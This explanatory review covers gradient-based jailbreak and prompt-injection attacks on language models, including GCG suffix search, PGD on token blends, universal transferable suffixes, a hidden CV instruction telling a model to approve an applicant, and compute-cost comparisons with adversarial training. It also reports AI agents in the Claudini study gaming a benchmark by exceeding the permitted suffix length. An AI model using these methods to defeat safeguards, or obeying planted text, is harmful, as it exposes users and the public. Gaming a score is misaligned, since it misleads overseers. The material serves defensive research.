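# Falling attack costs and the balance between robustness training and monitoring

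## Adversarial attacks, the four defences and how cost is measured

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by giving it a chosen input. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that produces a wrong answer, or one the developer built the model to withhold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early demonstrations to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to calculate such inputs for neural networks. The same weakness now matters for large language models, which developers train to refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Gradient-based attacks, which use a model's derivatives to find damaging inputs, have become much cheaper to run, and specialists disagree about how developers should respond.

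### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to see. The image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to course slides from the University of Washington.

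The pattern came from the gradient. A classifier turns the numbers that make up a picture into a score for each label, and because the calculation is smooth, one can work out for every pixel whether a slight brightening would raise or lower a given score, and by how much. The gradient is the full list of these sensitivities. An attacker who has it does not need to guess: they brighten the pixels where brightening helps, darken the others, and change all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the change as

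η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The sign function keeps only the direction of each sensitivity, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The method is designed for speed and needs only one gradient calculation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that repeating the move in several smaller steps gives better results.

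Such a small change has such a large effect because the changes to individual inputs add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Pushing every input by ε in the direction that helps the attacker moves the score by ε·m·n. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, the score moves by 0.007 with 100 inputs and by 10.5 with 150,000, roughly the number in a small colour photograph. Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less because its pushes tend to cancel out.

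The standard example for language models is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). They attached a short string to requests that a model would normally refuse, using gradients to choose a string that would make the model begin to comply. The method produced 99 of the 100 harmful behaviours in their test set when used against Vicuna, a model whose weights anyone can download.

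Text is harder to attack this way than images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but cannot move a token 1% of the way towards another token. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is not a small change. The gradient can therefore only suggest promising replacements, and the attacker has to run the model on many of them to learn which ones help. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put Zou's method at 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 trials in total, to tune a string of only 20 tokens, whereas the attack on the panda image took a single step. They judged gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable, and noted that skilled people working by trial and error routinely did better.

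### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gives a model an input that makes it provide help its developer built it to refuse. Some jailbreaks unlock only one answer, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project usually needs many answers.

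A prompt injection attacks a model's user. The attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the text diverts the model from the user's task to the attacker's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model obeys it. The attack works because a language model, unlike a database, which can keep commands apart from data, receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this weakness.

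Attackers can use gradients to tune both jailbreaks and the planted text in prompt injections. Jailbreaks mostly threaten the public, through the content they get a model to produce, while injections threaten particular users, whose data a hijacked model may leak or whose files it may delete. A provider that catches a jailbreak can ban the account behind it, but after a prompt injection the account in the logs belongs to the victim.

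### What the attacker can see and know

An attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute a gradient. Security researchers call access to the weights white-box access. Anyone has it for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish an intermediate case, in which the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs. These probabilities give the attacker more information than the finished text alone.

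Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker with only black-box access to a model can still use gradient-based attacks. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) used this to explain why hiding the gradient is a poor defence. The same inputs still fool the model, and the attacker can find many of them by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting inputs on the original.

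How well these strings transfer to other models varies a great deal. Zou and colleagues tuned their strings on small open models and then tried them on the commercial systems of 2023. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was as high as 84% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude. They suspected that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so was an unusually good substitute. More recently, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested strings from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a later Qwen model with eight billion, which stood in for a closed system. Attacks that succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against the small model succeeded on 15% against the large one. The success rate rose over the first few steps of the search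 and then levelled off, so extra computing on the small model added little.

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. Designers in classical security have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Machine learning research has often tested defences against weaker attackers. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

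### Four defences on the path of a request

A developer can act against an attack at four points: before the model's release, when a request arrives, when the model answers, and after the user has the answer.

In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks on the model before release and trains it to resist them. Any resulting resistance is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

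Input purification paraphrases, re-splits or filters a request before the model reads it, to destroy a finely tuned attack while keeping the meaning. NIST cautions that this can be expensive and can make the model perform worse.

Output classifiers assess the main model's answer, often together with the request, and block the answer if they classify it as harmful. They are either separate models or small probes that read the main model's internal activity. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

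Usage monitoring happens after the model has answered. The provider looks for misuse in conversations and accounts, and warns, suspends or bans the people responsible. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of rule violations.

Large developers combine several of these defences. Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. Its 2025 safeguards plan for an earlier generation also included payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks and a procedure for responding quickly to new ones. Open-weight models are less protected. Someone who runs one on their own machine can leave out the purifier and the classifiers, and no provider sees the conversation. Training is the only one of the four defences that remains, and an attacker with the weights can try to remove the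 refusals by training the model further.

Every detector also makes mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags, and a developer can usually catch more attacks by accepting a higher rate. Anthropic did so openly with Fable 5 by widening what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Monitoring produces errors too. In the first half of 2026, the company received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 of those bans.

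### Work factor and the success rate

Classical security rates a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A cipher that would take a billion years to break counts as secure. Research on language models has mostly used the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) still uses it, alongside the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers when nobody is attacking it.

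An attack's success rate can mislead when it is reported without the effort the attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive the same request for a defamatory article. One writes it on the first attempt, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second model took ten times the effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) raises the same problem and proposes a score that falls as a successful attack uses more steps.

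A simpler remedy is to compute the cost per successful attack. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate, so the result includes effort spent on failed attacks. In the example above, the cost is one query for the first model and ten for the second. An attack that uses ten queries on each request and succeeds on a fifth of them has a cost of fifty queries per success.

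Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack and a set of ready-made templates against a language model without safety training. Both succeeded on every request within ten steps. To succeed on half of the requests, the gradient-based attack needed an average of 59.3 trillion arithmetic operations per request, while the templates needed 9.2 trillion.

Computation is only one measure of how hard an attack is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures robustness in human effort and reports that, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers, no tester found a universal jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about weapons. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the dollar cost of a universal jailbreak, and their figures for leading models differ by more than a hundredfold. One can convert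 computation into dollars using a hardware price, but some attackers are short of expert time and others of graphics processors. Queries also matter because the provider can see them. David C expects attackers to need several tries and advises defenders to watch for the failed ones. An attacker who searches on a private copy of an open model gives the provider fewer failures to notice.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a high attack cost offers. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender does not need perfect robustness and should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic opponents. Nasr and colleagues accept that computational difficulty can protect a system, as it does in cryptography, but argue that it does not when a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. Their objection is stronger when attack methods are improving, because a cost that deters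 attackers this year may not deter them next year.

Cost also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the severity of the harm separately from the resources spent. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for how much effort a technique takes to use and how easy it is to find, but it gives the lowest grade to any jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, even if the jailbreak is easy to find and use.

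As attack costs fall, developers have to decide how much to spend on making models resist attacks and how much on catching attackers. One disagreement is over whether low-cost gradient-based attacks work against deployed systems when the attacker lacks the weights and classifiers protect the model. Another is over which defences still work against an attacker who has studied them. A third is over when detection can replace prevention, since monitoring may find misuse only after the user has the answer.

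## How gradient-based attacks became cheaper

Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers took little compute from the start, but in 2023 the same kind of attack on a language model took hundreds of thousands of trial inputs. Researchers have since reduced the number of trials and the compute each one needs, and in 2026 AI agents began to devise better search methods.

### Projected gradient descent on images

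Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the default way to attack an image classifier, according to Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. It repeats the single step of the panda attack many times and adds a correction after each one. If a pixel has moved further from its original value than the attacker's limit allows, the attacker sets it back to the limit. This correction is the projection, and it keeps the altered picture looking like the original. In the notation of the panda example, one step is

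xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the size of a step and Π is the projection. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and α is 2 levels. A pixel that starts at 100 and always moves upwards reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection holds it there however long the attack continues. Small steps work better than one large step because the gradient changes as the picture changes, and the attacker recomputes it each time.

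Each step needs one forward pass, which runs the model on the picture, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, states that a single-step attack needs only these two passes. Even a thorough attack takes little compute. The experiments in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) included a refined form of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, or about 500 gradient computations per picture.

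### Greedy coordinate gradient on text

Zou's attack on language models has the name greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It searches for a suffix of 20 tokens that reduces a loss,

L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

where p is the probability that the model opens its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement. If that probability is 1% the loss is 4.6, and if it is 100% the loss is zero. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening because a request has many possible full answers, and because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

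Each round of the search starts with one gradient computation, which estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the suffix. The attacker keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps. The attacker then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and keeps the best one. The next round starts from the new suffix.

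Nearly all of the computation goes into those runs of the model, which add up to the 256,000 trials over 500 rounds. The gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per round, and it greatly reduces the number of runs needed. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, trying every token in every position would take 600,000 runs in a single round, more than twice as many as GCG's entire search.

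GCG was itself more efficient than an older method, AutoPrompt. Both used the same number of runs, but AutoPrompt chose one position in advance in each round, while GCG considers all 20. Zou and colleagues tested both methods on making a model print an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

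An attacker can also use one suffix for many requests. When Zou and colleagues tuned a single suffix on 25 requests together, it worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2. This search takes more computation, since each candidate has to run on up to 25 requests, but the attacker can then reuse the suffix without searching again. The figure of 256,000 runs therefore applies to a suffix made for one request, and an attacker with many requests may need far fewer runs for each.

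### Faster searches

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation GCG needs by using a small draft model to screen candidate swaps before the target model tests them. The more closely the two models agree, the more candidates the draft model discards and the fewer the target model has to test. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, this made GCG up to 5.6 times faster, with an equal or better success rate.

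*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to make GCG's search more efficient. A language model represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the gradient gives reliable estimates only for points near the current token. Most tokens are far apart, so many of GCG's estimates are poor. Faster-GCG adds a penalty for distance, which removes the least reliable candidates, and then tests the most promising of the rest first instead of choosing at random. GCG can also swap a token out and later swap it back, so Faster-GCG keeps a record of every suffix already tried to avoid repeats.

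With these changes and a different loss function, the search needed 100 rounds of 256 runs, a tenth of the original total. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests and had three people judge the answers. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Faster-GCG succeeded on 34% of requests, while plain GCG succeeded on 5% using ten times the compute. Against Vicuna-13B, the success rates were 87% and 79%. The record of past suffixes mattered most. Without it, success against Llama-2 fell from 34% to 14%. The gains hardly transferred to closed models. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna worked on 7% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% for plain GCG.

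Geisler and colleagues returned to PGD and adapted it to text by letting each position in the suffix hold a blend of tokens during the search, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. The attacker can change a blend by a small amount, like the brightness of a pixel, so one gradient step can adjust the whole suffix at once. The projection keeps the shares in each blend from going negative and makes them add up to 100%. A second projection pushes each blend towards fewer tokens, because the attacker can only send whole tokens. After every step, the method replaces each blend with the token that has the largest share, measures the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far.

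They compared this method with GCG on Vicuna 7B and two versions of another open model, Falcon 7B, and found it up to ten times faster at reaching the same result. On Vicuna it ran 28.2 steps per second, and GCG ran 0.3. These times somewhat overstate PGD's speed, since the researchers attacked 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them. The difference in success after 60 seconds was also small, with PGD succeeding on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%. In that time GCG had completed about 18 steps, or some 4,600 runs of the model, so the full 256,000 runs were seldom necessary against a weakly trained model like Vicuna.

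Multiplying these speedups would not give an accurate total. Probe sampling and Faster-GCG both avoid testing weak candidates, so their speedups overlap. Li and colleagues counted runs of the model, while Geisler and colleagues measured seconds, and they compared their methods against GCG with different settings. Results for GCG alone also vary widely between papers. With the same number of rounds and candidates against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported success on 56% of individual harmful requests and Li and colleagues on 5%. Li and colleagues used a different set of requests because they judged the older set repetitive and too mild. They also relied on human judges because automatic checks for refusal phrases count some useless answers as successes.

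### Attack methods devised by AI agents

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to improve attacks. The agents had the code of more than 30 published methods and a script that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computation. An agent wrote a variant, ran it, read the score and tried again. In one series, Claude produced 124 versions of an attack meant to make small open models print random strings of tokens, a task that tests the search without tricks specific to jailbreaking.

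In the latest version of *Claudini*, from November 2026, the best agent-designed method succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Existing methods stayed below 50%. *Claudini* also tested prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist it. The agents' methods succeeded every time, and the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. An earlier abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, reported 40% for the agents' methods and at most 10% for existing ones on the weapons requests, and 100% and 56% on prompt injection.

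The older methods do much better in the later version, and the agents' lead on prompt injection has shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18. The older method that reached 82% had settings that the researchers tuned with standard software. Much of the agents' improvement was therefore available to anyone who carefully tuned the existing attacks, and a developer who tests a model with an attack's default settings will overestimate the model's resistance. The prompt-injection test was also simple, since the attack only had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' result is still notable because they developed these methods on small, unrelated models and never practised on Meta's.

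Panfilov and colleagues also compared the older methods at equal computation, again with random strings as the target. The average loss over five models (lower is better) was 4.43 for GCG, 4.10 for GCG with probe sampling, 4.44 for PGD and about 10.8 for Faster-GCG. These results show that a tenfold saving in one experiment may disappear in another, but they don't refute the speedups in the original papers. PGD's advantage was partly in time, which a count of operations leaves out, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method can do badly on random strings and still be good at jailbreaking.

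Tuning alone lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, while the best agent-designed methods reached 1.85. That difference came mostly from certain models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, one of Claude's methods reached a loss of 0.27, compared with 7.62 for plain GCG. On Llama-2-7B, the same method reached 4.49, slightly worse than plain GCG's 4.15.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Some of the apparent progress was cheating. When Claude ran out of real improvements in one series, it began lengthening the suffix beyond the permitted size and starting each attack from the previous best answer, which improved the score in development but not on new targets. The agents mainly reduce research labour, because a person no longer has to invent and test each variant. This ability is not confined to one company's model, since Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese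 company Moonshot, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the random-string exercise. All the resulting attacks need the target's weights.

### Counting the computation behind an attack

The papers on faster attacks mostly compare one gradient-based method with another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with attacks that use no gradients, and put all of them on one scale by counting arithmetic operations. Their count starts from a standard approximation for language models:

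operations in a forward pass ≈ 2 · N · L

A forward pass takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. A backward pass takes about twice as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues added up the passes in one step of each attack. A template attack puts the request into a randomly chosen ready-made text, gets one answer from the target model, and has a second model judge whether the answer is harmful. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each refusal, adds a pass through the rewriting model. A step of GCG also includes the answer and the judging, but first it runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes and computes a gradient, which Ehghaghi and colleagues counted as three more passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, these 131 passes take about 183 trillion operations.

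They then drew risk-compute curves, which plot the average computation spent per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests broken on the vertical axis, with one point for each limit on the number of steps, from one to ten. An attack stops when it succeeds, and the average includes computation spent on requests that never break. Suppose each step takes 10 units of computation, one request breaks on the first step and another never breaks. With a limit of four steps, the attacker breaks half of the requests and spends 10 units on one and 40 on the other, an average of 25. If the curve rises steeply near the left edge, the model takes little computation to break.

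Two numbers summarise each curve: the computation at which the attack first breaks half of the requests (infinite if it never does), and the average risk gained per unit of computation. The second helps compare attacks that never reach half, which may still differ a great deal. The table gives the computation needed to break half of 200 harmful requests, in trillions of operations per request, with the share broken within ten steps in brackets.

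| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
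| Tulu 3 after training on preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 after training on checkable tasks | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with safety reinforcement | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Templates needed the least computation of any attack on every model. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they used about one-eighteenth of GCG's computation and succeeded on more requests. On a single graphics processor, running ten steps on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours with GCG (one to three minutes per request) and half an hour to an hour with the other attacks (9 to 18 seconds per request). An attacker who only wants an answer from a model of this kind has little reason to use gradients. However, the computation figures leave out the human effort of writing the templates,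 which GCG avoids by finding its suffixes automatically.

Greater size protected models much more against GCG than against templates. Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5, the compute needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted compute. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each GCG pass takes 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. With templates, much of the compute goes to the judge, which uses the same amount whatever the target. Success rates are a better sign of real resistance, and they also show that size helped more against GCG, whose rate fell from 99% to 73%, than against templates, whose rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

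More training did not always make a model harder to break. Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The model was most resistant after the earliest stage, when it learned from example answers. It became easier to attack after training on people's preferences between answers, and easier still to attack with templates after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewards for correct solutions may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

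Safety-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen3 raised the cost of PAIR and, slightly, of templates, but it made the model more vulnerable to GCG. GCG succeeded on 67% of requests to the safety-trained model, up from 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that training against one kind of attack can leave a model weaker against another.

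The protection was also uneven across subjects. With the template attack, the computation needed to break the safety-trained model varied about fivefold, from cybercrime at the lowest to harassment at the highest. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attacker gained more per unit of computation against the safety-trained model than against the original. This may be because safety datasets contain far more examples of some harms than of others. An average across subjects can therefore overstate the computation an attacker needs for a particular one.

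In the transfer test from the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, success levelled off at 15% of requests. (The set-up description lists a Tulu model as the source, but the results list the small Qwen.) For each unit of computation, though, the attacker gained almost four times as much as GCG did in its direct attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, because searching on such a small model takes so little of it. Zou and colleagues saw a similar limit in 2023. When they tuned a suffix on four open models, its success against closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, probably because the suffix had become too specialised to those four.

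All of these figures come from small models and short attacks. The largest target had 8 billion parameters, and ten steps of 128 candidates make at most 1,280 candidate runs, a two-hundredth of the original GCG budget. The 400 trillion operations for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cover only two or three rounds of search per request. The experiments therefore measure only the early steps of GCG, and "never" in the table means not within ten steps. A longer search might succeed on many of the remaining requests, but it would take much more compute.

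The success rates depend on an automated judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes mistakes. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack starts with a request for help downloading pirated files without getting caught. After PAIR had rewritten the request nine times, the target explained how to share open-source software, and the judge marked this as harmful. Errors like this probably inflate PAIR's results more than those of the other two attacks, since only PAIR can drift away from the original request. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the experiments on a second set of 100 requests and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order, but they used the same judge. They did not test attacks designed around a particular defence, or any closed commercial model.

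## The case for training models to resist attacks

Supporters of adversarial training argue that resistance in a model's weights protects even the copies that run without classifiers or account reviews. It also adds no computation when the model answers, whereas a purifier or a separate classifier has to run on every request.

Attacks now take less compute, which also supports their case. Adversarial training attacks the model repeatedly, so faster attacks reduce the compute it needs. Geisler and colleagues had this use in mind when they sped up attacks on text, because they thought the existing attacks took too much compute for adversarial training.

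### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss that remains after an attacker has done their worst to each example. In the notation used earlier for the panda attack, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the attacker's change to the input x, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over all examples. The inner part, the maximum, is the attack. The outer part, the minimum, is the training. In their work on images, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let S contain every change that moves no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255.

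In each training step, the trainer takes a batch of, say, 1,024 pictures, gives each one a small random change, and then runs ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on it with the weights fixed. The trainer then computes the loss on the attacked pictures and updates the weights once to reduce it. Because the update changes the model, the next batch needs fresh attacks. Ten steps find a damaging change but rarely the worst one, so the model may learn to resist this particular search better than it resists attacks in general.

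Language models need a different loss, because the aim is to stop harmful answers rather than to keep a label correct. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used a loss with three parts:

loss = −log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(useful answer | harmless request)

The attack in the inner loop looks for a change that makes the harmful answer more likely. The first two terms push the model towards refusing and away from the harmful answer. The third term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. Without that term, an earlier method called R2D2 tended to produce models that refused everything.

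### The cost of the inner loop

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. A ten-step attack adds ten of each, so by a simple count adversarial training takes eleven times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure for images at nine times, and Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, put it at about ten. An attack step can take slightly less compute than a training step because it needs gradients only for the image, not the weights.

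Generating attacks for training took far more computation for text. Attacking 10,000 prompts once with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), at its original budget of 256,000 trials per prompt, would take 2.56 billion forward passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts of 100 tokens, this is about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 9% of the computation needed to pretrain such a model on a trillion tokens. It would produce only one set of attacks, which would start to become outdated with the first update to the model's weights.

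A ten-step attack on the model's internal word vectors needs 100,000 forward-and-backward passes for the same prompts. These passes take about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in total, which is less than 1/8,000 of what GCG needs and about 1/100,000 of what pretraining took.

In practice, nobody trained models against GCG at its full budget. R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues call the first adversarial training method to work against a range of attacks on language models, ran only about five rounds of GCG per attack. Each attack still took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, and the whole training run took 166 million passes. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten forward and ten backward passes per attack. One of their two methods finished training after 553,000 passes, 299 times fewer than R2D2. Updating a 7-billion-parameter model on one batch took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes. At these rates,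 the defender's entire training run takes about as much computation as three GCG searches at the original budget.

### Training on word vectors and inner layers

Researchers working on images had already looked for ways to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Free adversarial training (2019) uses each backward pass both to strengthen the attack and to update the weights. Fast adversarial training (2020) replaces the ten attack steps with a single step from a random starting point. Hou and colleagues found that after the first few steps of an attack, the activity inside the network hardly changes from one step to the next, so an attacker or trainer can reuse much of it instead of computing it again. The changes were even smaller in an adversarially trained model.

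For text, the large saving in computation came from attacking word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of the text itself. Someone who can only type text cannot adjust these vectors freely, but a trainer can, and PGD then works almost as it does on pixels. Training a model against such attacks is called continuous adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack move each vector by 5% to 10% of the average vector length, depending on the model.

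The altered vectors usually match no token, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. To test whether this still protects against real text, Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with 40 harmful requests. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 10% of requests to their version of Zephyr-7B and 40% of requests to the R2D2 version. One version of Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack they tried, but PAIR still succeeded often against another version and against Mistral-7B.

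When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma without the attacks, robustness did not improve, so the earlier gain came from the attacks. They also tried one attack step instead of ten, as in fast adversarial training. The model became about as robust but lost slightly more usefulness.

Theoretical work has begun to explain why such training carries over to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses how training on altered vectors helps a model resist jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens, and derives an improved version of the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial suffixes protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Doubling the length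 of the training suffixes should therefore help the model withstand suffixes about four times as long. Defenders could then train on short attacks and still resist longer ones that take more compute to produce.

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's inner layers during training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered the activity in four layers spread through the network, on the theory that inner layers represent more abstract features than word vectors do. They combined this with adversarial training on word vectors. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer in advance fell from 48.8% to 6.8%.

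On Llama-2-7B, this training used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. A processor can run many GCG trials in parallel, so counting passes overstates the time saved. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a newer variant of latent training that uses even less compute by learning small corrections to the model's internal activity.

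Training against a low-cost attack is useful only if the resistance it builds carries over to the attacks that people use. *SecPO* (2026) tested this for prompt injection on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a fixed set of written injections left an attack success rate of 1.8%, while six versions of training with word-vector attacks left rates from 2.2% to 7.0%. Six trials on one model don't settle the matter, but they weaken the claim that defenders benefit fully from every fall in attack costs.

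### Who gains as both sides spend more

Cheaper computation helps attackers too, so the case for training also depends on how much each side gains from additional spending. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this on two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They mostly turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, where a successful attack is easy to define as one that makes the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

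In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean. As the model became harder to break, they lengthened the attack from 8 search rounds to 64. Five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

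Adversarial training took little computation compared with pretraining. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation on one email initially succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, as much as ten of these attacks, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Further spending favoured the attacker. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation A that an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation D that the defender has spent on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

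A ∝ Dˢ, with s below 1

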